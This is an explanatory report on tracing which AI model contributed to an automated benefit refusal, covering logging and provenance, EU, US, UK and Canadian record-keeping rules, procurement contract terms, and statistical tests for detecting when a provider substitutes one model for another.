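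Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval extended the idea in *Decision Provenance* (2019). They argued that provenance records should cover the whole chain of data behind a decision, across organisations, as well as the decision's later effects. In the benefit case, those effects might include a housing office turning the claimant away because the disability claim had failed. If the agency reversed its refusal, the record would show that the housing decision also needed review. An ordinary trace would not show this because it ends when the caseworker signs.

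### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Text is cheap to store. If the full record of a claim takes 100 kilobytes, a million claims fill about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. But monitoring services can cost much more than a disk, which gives customers a reason to trim their logs. For example, InfoQ reports that since 1 December 2026, Cloudflare has charged for traces based on the volume that customers send and keep.

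Agents can produce far more data because their software often resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), the log will contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The integrator can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and logging its hash whenever the software resends it.

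Supporting standard log fields also takes engineers' time. Each new framework for building AI applications needs software that translates its operations into those fields, and somebody has to maintain that software as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this work takes substantial time, and that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the agents' plans and code.

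The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The doctor's letter is sensitive, and it can leak from every log that copies it. This is why OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording prompts and outputs opt-in. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that could record them to let users turn the recording off, and gave privacy as one of the main reasons.

But an agency can keep a log without putting the full text in it. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's gateway that removes inputs and outputs from exported traces but keeps the model names, token counts and timings. The agency could keep the text in the claimant's case file, which it has to protect anyway, and put only hashes of it in the log. If the law later required the agency to delete the letter, it could do so without breaking the hash chain.

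A plain hash can still reveal a short or predictable text. Someone who suspected a field held either "can stand for ten minutes" or "cannot stand for ten minutes" could hash both phrases and see which one matched. Adding a secret random value to each text before hashing it prevents this, but the agency must then keep those values for as long as it may need to prove what the text was.

Companies may also want to keep parts of the record secret. The integrator might consider its system prompt or the router's limit of 0.40 a trade secret, and Company B might not want to reveal how often it changes its weights. An agency can ask for these details in the contract, along with the right to export logs to its own storage. OpenTelemetry's *OTel-Native by Design* (2026) advises software companies to support such exports because customers will eventually ask for them, sometimes for compliance reasons.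 If the integrator still refuses to reveal its prompt, it can log a hash of the prompt on the day and show the prompt itself only to a tribunal, which can check it against the hash.

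## What records do laws, policies and contracts require?

Almost no law requires an integrator to keep a log as complete as the one for 3 March. Most government rules on AI records require agencies to give a general description of a system, which is the same for every claimant. The European Union goes further and will require some AI systems to log their own operation from December 2027, but its rule does not mention a model's version.

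### What the EU's logs must contain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. The benefit system would very probably be high-risk if the agency were in the EU. In the Act's terms, the integrator would be the system's provider, because it sells the system under its own name, and the agency would be the deployer. The companies that make the models would be third-party suppliers.

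Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification", and help the integrator and the agency monitor it in use. For most systems, the integrator must work out which events serve those purposes. The article does not expressly require logs to include a model's name, its version or the routing path.

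A claimant's lawyer could argue that the article implicitly requires the log to record the model version. A substantial modification is a change that the integrator did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. Moving the scorer to a version that refuses far more claims might qualify, and the log would then have to help people notice the move. But a single entry recording a change on 1 March would not identify the version that rated this letter, because Company D was still moving its servers to the new version on 3 March. The argument fails completely for the summary, because the integrator always intended the router to choose between two models, so neither choice modifies the system.

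The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces from a street camera against a police database. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include the model's name or version.

Suppose the police search for the same face on Monday and again on Friday, and the supplier replaces the matching model on Wednesday. Monday's search finds nobody and Friday's finds a match. An investigator could learn the times, the database, Friday's image and the names of the officers who checked the match from the required fields, but could not tell from them whether the match was due to the new model or to a photograph added to the database on Thursday. The investigator could not repeat Monday's search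 from the log either, because the list covers input data only for searches that produce a match. The general duty in Article 12 also applies to these systems, so the supplier might log the replacement as an event, but the specific list does not require it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy the article when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the benefit case, the log would also need to record what the caseworker opened before signing. The paper's reading of the article's purpose is reasonable, though no court has had the chance to test it.

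### Six months, starting in December 2027

The Act requires both the integrator (Article 19) and the agency (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*) to keep the logs "under their control". Each must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The integrator must keep its technical documentation for ten years from the system's release. Someone investigating an old refusal could therefore find out how the integrator designed the system even after the logs from that day had been deleted.

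These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. Under either timetable, the duties would have started too late to cover the refusal on 3 March 2026.

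The Act's rules may also come too late for the agency's other claimants. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, the integrator and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The benefit system could therefore run for more than four years after the refusal before the Act required it to keep a log.

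It is unclear whether replacing a model would end that grace period. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the trigger as a substantial modification, while the regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs". If Company D retrains the scorer, the integrator could argue that the design is the same and only one part's weights have changed. The claimant could reply that the weights largely determine who gets a benefit. The claimant's argument seems stronger for a scorer than for a filter that rarely intervenes, but the regulation doesn't settle the question.

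Public authorities will also have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and may not use a system that its provider has not registered. The database will cover systems, so at most it will help identify components.

### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves out. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard the EU has formally published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Two logging standards are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European companion that connects it to the Act.

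National standards bodies voted on a draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft and the companion had gone out for comment, so neither was final. Only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October, according to the timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date in *AI Act* (2025). The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the logging standard, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. That would leave companies less than six months before the duties start, and the European standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for this work.

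The drafts contain some of what an investigator needs. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists timestamps, component identifiers, failed operations, retry attempts and fallback mechanisms among the information to log. In the benefit case, those fields could show that the scorer's first attempt timed out. But a component identifier might be "scorer" or "scorer-2026-02-10", and only the second identifies a version. The summary also presents retries and fallbacks as part of handling errors. Picking the small model because a letter looks easy is not an error, so an integrator could follow that part of the standard without ever recording the router's choice.

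For remote biometric identification, the May 2026 draft of the companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for the Act's four items: the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people involved in review. It has no separate heading there for the model.

Even a short list of compulsory log fields should include the model's version, which takes a few characters to record and which almost any investigation of a fault would need. There is a case for keeping the rest of the list short. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system down. A long list that suits a chatbot might also be useless for a medical scanner.

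### Getting records from suppliers

The integrator can log the name that Company B returns, but only Company B knows which weights that name stood for. Article 25 addresses this by requiring the integrator and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the July amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. A company that supplies only a model therefore cannot easily claim to be outside the rule. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

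The amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a large company. The fines give Company B a reason to sign an agreement, but the agreement would not necessarily cover versions. The integrator can demand what it needs to comply, but Article 12 does not expressly require a record of the version behind each response, so Company B could argue that the integrator does not need it. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which could resolve this by listing the version as necessary information.

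An agency can unintentionally become the provider. If it bought a general-purpose assistant and began using it to score benefit claims, it would change the assistant's purpose and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. If the terms of service included such a statement, the agency could have to keep logs without any right to the original provider's help.

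Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that build on their models. This documentation would help an integrator fill in a software bill of materials (SBOM), but it describes a model in general and not its part in any one decision.

The contract rule also assumes a fairly simple chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that real chains are often far more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles suggest. In the benefit case, the integrator may have a contract only with the gateway, which has its own contract with Company B. A promise about version records would have to be included in both contracts.

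### United States: inventories, security logs and federal records

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 12. Civilian agencies instead follow memos from the White House budget office and are still subject to older laws on government records.

| Rule | Date | What it requires | Does it reach the model that ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on using AI | April 2025 | Yearly inventory of AI uses; impact assessment and monitoring for high-impact uses | No |
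| M-25-22, on buying AI | April 2025 | Contract terms on data, testing and notice of new AI features | No, though notices may reveal changes |
| M-26-04, on language models | December 2025 | Model cards and similar documents from vendors | No, only the product bought |
| M-21-31, on security logs | August 2021 | Logs of security events, kept for 12 months in active storage and 18 more in an archive | Not expressly |
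| M-26-05, on software security | January 2026 | An inventory of software and hardware; attestations and SBOMs if the agency wants them | No, components at most |
| Federal Records Act | 1950 | Adequate documentation of decisions and essential transactions | Not expressly |

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The memo presumes that AI used in many decisions about federal benefits is high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the memo's minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal. An agency that followed all of these practices would know a good deal about how its scorer performs, but it still might not know which version had rated a particular claim.

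The memo on security logs sets the longest fixed period. A log entry from 3 March 2026 would have to last 30 months, until September 2028, which is long enough for most appeals. But the budget office wrote the memo after a series of cyberattacks, to help investigators find intruders. The logs might show that a server contacted Company B at 10:42:07. Company B runs both the large and the small summary model, possibly at the same address, so the entry might not show which model the server contacted.

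In January 2026, the budget office's memo M-26-05 withdrew a related requirement. Since 2022, agencies had needed software producers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still ask for the statement and for an SBOM. Some could stop asking altogether, and an agency with strong technical staff could ask for more than the old form provided.

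The Federal Records Act of 1950 may give the claimant the best argument. An agency must keep records that adequately document its decisions and protect the legal and financial rights of the people those decisions directly affect. If nobody can judge a refusal without knowing which model summarised the evidence, the model's identity seems to belong in that record. Some records that a contractor creates for the agency can count as federal records, and these might include the integrator's logs. An agency may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

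Approved schedules let agencies destroy intermediary records, which are materials created while producing a final record, once they no longer need them. The agency could plausibly treat the summary and its log as intermediary records and the signed refusal as the final record. The law doesn't mention models, so whether the agency may destroy the summary and log depends on how it and the National Archives classify a kind of file that did not exist when they wrote most of the schedules.

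Military AI is largely outside these memos. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems and does not require the Pentagon to inventory its individual uses of AI. Congress separately told the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to remove AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Removing DeepSeek's AI depends on identifying which systems contain it, and the order to remove Claude showed that such identification is difficult. Neither provision requires a record of which model handled a given request.

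### Britain and Canada

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for the records that departments publish about their tools. It became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, and the government has since extended it to some bodies that deliver public services for them. The benefit system would need such a record because it significantly influences decisions that affect the public.

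The template covers the model in more detail than the American inventories do, with separate fields for its name, version, task, inputs, outputs and architecture. Departments can list every model in a tool that uses several. But each record describes the tool for all its users, so it could list all three summary models without showing which one handled a particular letter. Departments may also withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security, commercial confidentiality or the risk that people would game the system, so a fraud-detection tool could have no public record.

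Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to addressing whether a decision can be traced to a specific model. It has applied to federal systems since 2019, including systems that only assist an official. Before using one, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives the system an impact level from I to IV. Two of the questions are whether the audit trail identifies precisely which version of the system was used for each decision and whether the department keeps a log of all changes to the model and the system.

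A department may answer no to these questions, however. It then loses points for reducing risk, and its impact level may sometimes rise, which increases the safeguards that the directive requires. The question also concerns the version of the system. If the integrator called the whole benefit system version 6, the department could truthfully answer yes even though version 6 contained three summary models and a scorer behind an alias.

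The directive also requires departments to obtain and safeguard released versions of proprietary components. Departments can do this when a supplier delivers software as a file, but Company B does not hand over the weights of the models it rents out. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make existing systems comply with the amended version.

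### An appeal in February

How long logs are kept matters as much as what they contain. Suppose the integrator and the agency voluntarily followed the EU's six-month minimum in 2026, but Company B deleted its request logs after 30 days. The claimant's appeal could then proceed as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | The models process the letter and the caseworker signs the refusal |
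| 2 April | Company B deletes its log of the request |
| 15 May | The claimant appeals |
| 3 September | The integrator and the agency may delete their logs |
| 20 October | The claimant's lawyer asks which model wrote the summary |
| 16 February 2027 | A tribunal hears the appeal |

Without anyone breaking the retention rule, the last logs could disappear nearly seven weeks before the lawyer's question and more than five months before the hearing. The agency would still have the letter, the refusal and perhaps the summary, but no evidence that the small model had written the summary.

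If the agency told everyone on the day of the appeal to preserve their records, the logs at the agency and the integrator would survive. But Company B's log, the only one that could show which weights were named "summary-small" that morning, would already be gone. To be fully effective, a preservation notice has to arrive within 30 days, or the contract has to set a longer retention period before anyone knows there will be an appeal.

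The six months are only a minimum, and the Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". For a system that helps to refuse benefits, that period should surely last long enough for people to appeal and have the appeal heard. But the agency and the integrator initially decide what is appropriate, and both would find it cheaper and less risky to delete the records early.

Data protection law also limits retention, because an agency should not keep personal data longer than it needs. The agency can reduce the conflict by setting two retention periods. It could delete duplicate copies of medical text after a few months but keep the model names, versions, response identifiers and hashes until the appeal is over.

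### Who holds the evidence

The agency has to defend the refusal but holds only part of the evidence. If the Act's duties were already in force, they would cover the records in the benefit case as follows.

| Evidence from 3 March | Holder | Source of the duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker's actions and the rating they saw | Agency | Article 26, if in the system's logs |
| The router's choice, the prompts and the filter's result | Integrator | Article 19 |
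| Attempts to reach each model, with timings | Gateway | Contract |
| The weights behind "summary-small" | Company B | Contract |
| Any rating from the scorer's first attempt, which timed out | Company D | Contract |

The legal scholars Jennifer Cobbe and Michael Veale and the computer scientist Jatinder Singh described this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). An algorithmic supply chain is a group of organisations, linked by flows of data, that together produce an AI system's output. Each organisation can see only so far along the chain, a limit they call its accountability horizon. The agency can see the integrator and perhaps the gateway, but Company B may be beyond its horizon. Company B probably doesn't know that its summaries affect disability claims. The chain can also change without the agency's involvement, for instance when the gateway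 signs up a new model company.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Piernot and Ana Jankov apply the same point to EU law. They argue that the law increasingly makes clear who must answer for a decision, but that the responsible organisation often lacks the evidence to explain it. Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result.

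Piernot and Jankov are describing what they have seen as practitioners, and they did not measure it. The paper on the interaction-trace gap, by contrast, lists model versions among the things that current logs typically capture. Both could be right about different systems, because a company that runs its own model can easily log the version, while one that rents a model through a gateway may receive only an alias. Governments buy many systems that rely on rented models, so Piernot and Jankov's description probably fits government systems better.

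Regulators will have more power than the claimant to preserve and obtain records. Under the July amendment, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain data and documents. The integrator in the benefit case would probably answer to a national authority instead. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator, can ask that authority for documents that companies keep under the Act, and the authority can obtain them from the integrator or the agency. These powers help only if the documents still exist and someone recorded the version.

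### What a contract can require

An agency does not have to wait for a law, because it can write the missing duties into its contract with the integrator.

| Term | What the agency could ask for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Requests that name a dated version and never an alias | Model companies retire old versions |
| Notice of changes | A warning before a change to a model, the router, its pool or a prompt | Urgent security fixes cannot wait |
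| Log contents | The requested and returned model, response identifier and routing decision for each claim | Some model companies return no exact version |
| Retention | Logs kept until the time for appeals has passed, and longer on request | Storage costs and privacy |
| Access and audit | A copy of the logs and the right to inspect the systems behind them | Trade secrets and other customers' data |

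Pinning would do the most to simplify tracing. If the integrator had fixed the extractor and the scorer at one version each, the 12 possible paths would have fallen to three, one each for the large, small and fallback summary models. Tracing would still have required a log, because the router would still have chosen a summary model for each letter. The contract also has to cover what happens when Company D withdraws the pinned scorer. The agency could ask for several months' notice and a period in which both versions rate the same claims, to find out whether the new one leads to more refusals.

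The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary template that a public body can attach to a contract now, before the AI Act's duties begin. Under the clauses, the supplier must keep the system's logs for the length of the contract and then hand them over. If the agency's contract ran until the end of 2028, the integrator would still have the log of 3 March at the hearing in February 2027. An optional clause gives the agency real-time access to the logs, which would let it make its own copy the same day.

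The logging clause is weaker on what those logs must contain. It largely copies the wording of Article 12, so it also mentions neither versions nor routing. The supplier again has to keep only the logs under its control, which would probably exclude Company B's. The supplier must update its documentation at least after each substantial modification, but a moved alias may not count as one.

Another optional clause would be more useful to the claimant. It requires the supplier to provide all the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, and lets the agency share that information with the person affected. The integrator could hardly explain a summary without saying which model wrote it. An agency that adopted the template without its optional clauses would not have the clause best suited to an individual appeal.

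The template also allows one audit per calendar year, and another after a substantial modification. The agency pays for the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke the rules. An auditor could check whether the logs match the models in use. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells criticizes the clauses as a whole and argues that preventing "botched AI acquisitions" will take far more work.

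The American text has run into more difficulty. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contractors would have had to identify every AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), and GSA could have added the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. The draft also included duties on managing changes. For the benefit system, these terms would have given the agency a list of models and probably some warning when one changed, but the list alone would not have linked a model to a particular claim.

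Companies objected strongly. One concern was that the clause would override a seller's own commercial terms, even terms the government had already accepted, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explained to contractors. An integrator has good reason to worry, because the draft defines the contractor as the company that deals directly with GSA. The integrator would therefore owe the government information that only Company B has. If Company B sells to thousands of customers on standard terms, it may refuse to change them for one integrator, which would then have to break its promise to the government, find another model or give up the contract.

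GSA published a revised clause on 17 June after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls substantial pushback. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says the new version concentrates on large language models that process government data. The clause therefore might not cover a scorer that isn't a language model, although the scorer may matter more to the claimant than the summary does. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

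Trade secrets are also contested, and Crowell & Moring discuss an exception for them from the clause's documentation duties. Suppliers have a fair case for protecting training methods, router designs or the full text of a system prompt. They have a much weaker case for withholding the version identifier of the model that answered on a certain date, since a competitor could learn little from it. An agency could accept a broad exception for how a model works if the contract expressly states that the exception doesn't cover the model's name, version and time of use.

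The outcome of these negotiations may depend more on price than on principle. An integrator that has to store logs for years, rewrite its contracts with four model companies and answer requests from lawyers will charge for the work. A large benefits agency can probably get these terms by making them a condition of bidding. A small council that buys the same product from a catalogue has much less leverage, and its residents would depend on whatever the integrator happens to log.

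## Can a model be identified from its outputs?

If nobody logged which model summarised a claimant's letter, the summary may be the only evidence left. Models differ in their typical wording, and even in the numbers they produce when asked for a random one. Fingerprinting means identifying a model from such patterns.

An auditor can check a live service by sending it many questions and testing whether its outputs fit the model that the provider names. An investigator can also try to identify which model wrote an existing text. The claimant needs this second kind of test, but most research is about live services, because customers worry about model substitution, where a provider charges for one model and serves another. Live services are also easier to test, because the auditor can keep asking questions until the evidence is strong enough, whereas the claimant has only one summary, a few paragraphs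 long.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Much of the later work builds on a test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) described in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor takes 25 fragments of Wikipedia text and asks the service to continue each one about ten times. The auditor then does the same with a copy of the model known to be genuine. For any two continuations of the same fragment, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the service runs the genuine model, its continuations should match the genuine ones about as often as they match each other. The test statistic is

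D = (average matches within the service's set) + (average matches within the genuine set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

Suppose continuations match at 12 of 50 positions within each set but at only 9 between the sets. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this result, the auditor can shuffle the continuations between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 6 or more, the service fails the test.

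In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from the weights Meta had released. A deviation does not prove that a company had swapped the model, because a compressed copy, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can also cause one. However, some endpoints were further from the genuine model than a different model would have been. The market has changed greatly since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

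The test is worse at detecting small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it caught fewer than 20 percent of the 8-bit copies of smaller models they tested.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaced the repeated fragments with 100 ordinary user questions, each sent once. The auditor runs the genuine model 100 times on each question and scores every answer, including the service's, by how unlikely that model is to produce its words. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the 100 genuine ones. If the models are the same, the ranks across all the questions spread evenly from lowest to highest. Ranks that bunch together indicate a difference. The auditor needs the model's weights to calculate the scores, so the test works only for open-weight models. The test detected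 many 4-bit copies, but its results for most 8-bit copies were close to chance.

### Asking for random numbers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this to identify them from one-word answers. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such requests, for numbers, colours, animals, cities and the like, to 165 models in four languages. An auditor can compare a service's answers with those from a trusted service that runs the model in question.

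With all 40 combinations of request and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning it wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same percentage of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the rate was 10.6 percent. The method doesn't cover models that always reason before they answer, and an update to a model can change its fingerprint.

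These fingerprints can also suggest which model another was built from. Bruckner found that a flagship model one company marketed as its own was as close to an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba as two samples from a single model usually are. A British department that wanted to check its answer to an MP about Chinese open-weight models could try this comparison on the products it has bought. A match would be a reason to question the supplier, but the lack of one would not rule out a Chinese base model, because further training can erase the resemblance. For example, a model that Nvidia had built from Llama was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

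### When only some requests go elsewhere

A gateway or router may send only a share of requests to another model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate that share with a method called IRIS, which also asks for random numbers and strings. The auditor first learns which answers are atypical of the expected model. Let a be the rate at which the expected model gives such answers, q the rate for the other model and f the rate the auditor observes. The share of requests that went to the other model is then

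share = (f − a) / (q − a).

If the expected model gives atypical answers 2 percent of the time and the other model 62 percent, and 16 of 80 answers are atypical, the other model's share of the answers is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 30 percent.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such gateways by mixing real answers from 17 models. With 80 queries and a true share of 30 percent, IRIS detected the mixture 85 percent of the time on average across 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to separate, many of them because the models were closely related. The large and small summary models in the benefit case both come from Company B, so they could easily be such a pair. Halving the share roughly doubles the number of queries needed in favourable cases and quadruples it in unfavourable ones.

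A learned router might classify a request for a random number as easy and send it to the small model. The result would then show which model receives trivial questions rather than medical letters. The agency would do better to test with realistic letters about fictional people.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use ordinary questions and look for a few answers that don't fit. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights over each answer and measures how surprising its words are to that model. The score for an answer is

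z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A provider's settings can shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. The service fails if that count exceeds a limit of five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 honest endpoints and on mixtures in which 10 percent of answers came from another model. The test detected at least 69 percent of the mixtures in 13 of 16 comparisons. It had the most trouble detecting the previous release of the same model. In one deployment, it almost never detected that release in long answers, even when the release supplied a quarter of them. This is a serious weakness for tracing, because moving an alias often replaces a model with the one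 most closely related to it.

### Honest changes that look like another model

A test can mistake a new prompt, temperature or numerical precision for a new model. Zhu and colleagues found that a Mistral service failed Gao and colleagues' test every time because the service left out a space at the start of its answers. Once they restored the space, the service failed 21 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model, and attributed this to differences in precision and low-level software. Mei and colleagues reported that an endpoint whose provider openly added its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

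Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, studied this problem in coding agents, which write and test software. Some honest services behaved less like the model's default configuration than altered copies did, including a 4-bit copy. When a provider switched the model's reasoning off, three earlier tests, including IRIS, rejected the honest service in every audit. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, false alarms rose from 24 to 37 percent as the number of tasks quadrupled, because a larger sample makes even innocent differences easier to detect.

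One solution is to list every configuration the provider may use and run the genuine model in each. The auditor then compares the service's behaviour on coding tasks, and its answers to separate probe questions, with each configuration. The service fails only if no single configuration is consistent with all the evidence. For a rented model, the auditor collects the comparison data from the developer's own service. The method missed many blends of one model with its predecessor, and an honest provider could fail if it used an unlisted configuration.

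An agency's contract with the integrator could list the system prompts, numerical precisions and reasoning modes the integrator may use, so that a later audit would have specific settings to test. Without this list, the integrator could blame almost any failed test on a harmless change of settings.

The following table compares the six tests. The rows do not form a ranking, because the researchers tested different models and different shares of substituted traffic.

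| Test | What the auditor needs | Size of one audit | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | About 250 answers | 5% by design | Median of 77% for altered copies |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | 100 answers | 5% by design | 39–64% for 4-bit copies and 5–13% for 8-bit ones, averaged over all shares of traffic |
| Bruckner | A trusted live service | About 120 one-word answers | 10.6% | 89.4% |
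| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from the expected model and likely substitutes | 80 short answers | 1.7% | 85% at a 30% share, for 218 of 272 pairs |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | 200 answers | At most 6.9% | At least 69% at a 10% share, in 13 of 16 comparisons |
| Lu and colleagues | The genuine model in every permitted configuration | Three coding tasks, each run in two variants, plus probes | 1% | 97% when another model handles everything |

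All these error rates apply to a batch of answers or tasks, so none of them measures how reliably a test can judge a single summary.

### Which model wrote one text?

Asking a model to identify itself does not help, even while it is still running. Cai and colleagues asked several models about their own size and precision, and fewer than 5 percent of the answers were right. Models can also name the wrong maker. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of new conversations.

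A text classifier does better. Researchers train it on many texts of known origin so that it learns each candidate model's style. Bruckner cites *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), in which classifiers picked the right one of five models for 97 percent of chat responses. But Cai and colleagues report that accuracy fell to around 80 percent when classifiers had to distinguish larger and smaller models in the same series. When they trained similar classifiers to distinguish models from their own 8-bit copies, accuracy was about 50 percent, no better than chance.

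In November 2026 Tian showed that a model that continues a conversation begun by another model takes on some of the other model's fingerprint. This contradicts the assumption behind the results above that a model has the same style wherever it writes.

Tian trained a classifier on 11 models and then had some models take over conversations after four turns. The classifier judged a single reply, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 5 to 10 percent. When a DeepSeek model had written its whole conversation, the classifier recognised 97 percent of its replies as not coming from Claude Sonnet. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, the rate fell to 72 percent. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87 to 54 percent.

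The new model imitated the style of the earlier turns rather than copying their words. When another model rewrote those turns in its own style, the replies moved towards that model's fingerprint instead. The effect lasted at least six turns after the change. Its strength depended on the model, and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed its style when it took over from open-weight models.

This matters wherever one model builds on another's output. In a cascade, the large summary model might revise the small one's draft, and the finished summary could then resemble the small model's work. An investigator relying on style might wrongly conclude that the large model never ran. The same risk arises when agents continue each other's notes. Tian tested chats, not document processing, so the strength of the effect in the benefit system is unknown. It may be weaker when each model starts afresh from a doctor's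 letter.

A long conversation can also cause a test to mistake a genuine model for a substitute. When asked for a random digit, Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, usually gave 3 in a new conversation but 7 in a long one. A random-number test with a threshold set on new conversations flagged it in every long conversation. The test from Gao and colleagues, also using new conversations as its reference, rejected all nine genuine models in most of its trials.

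Tian's remedy is to give the genuine model the same conversation, ask it for several replies, and see whether the disputed reply stands out among them. With four comparison replies at each of four turns, the test caught 81 percent of substitutions, with 5.6 percent false alarms. It is much weaker for a single reply. Even if the genuine model wrote the disputed reply, that reply will be the least typical of the five one time in five. A test limited to 5 percent false alarms can therefore flag only a quarter of the replies that rank as least typical, so it can catch at most 25 percent of substitutions. Nineteen comparison replies would remove that limit, though the test might still miss many substitutions.

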